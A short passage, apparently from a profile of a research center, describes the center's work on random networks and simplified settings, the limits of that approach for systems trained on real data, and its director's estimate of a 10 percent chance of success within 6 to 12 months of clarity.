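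The Center still simplifies in other ways. It has worked mostly on random networks and well-defined computational settings, and little on real data. Its executive director expects that if the plan fails, it will probably also fail in these simpler settings. This is the breaker's reasoning, and it has the same limit, because success in them wouldn't show that the plan works for a system trained on real data.

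The executive director gives the Center about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance this will be clear within 6 to 12 months.
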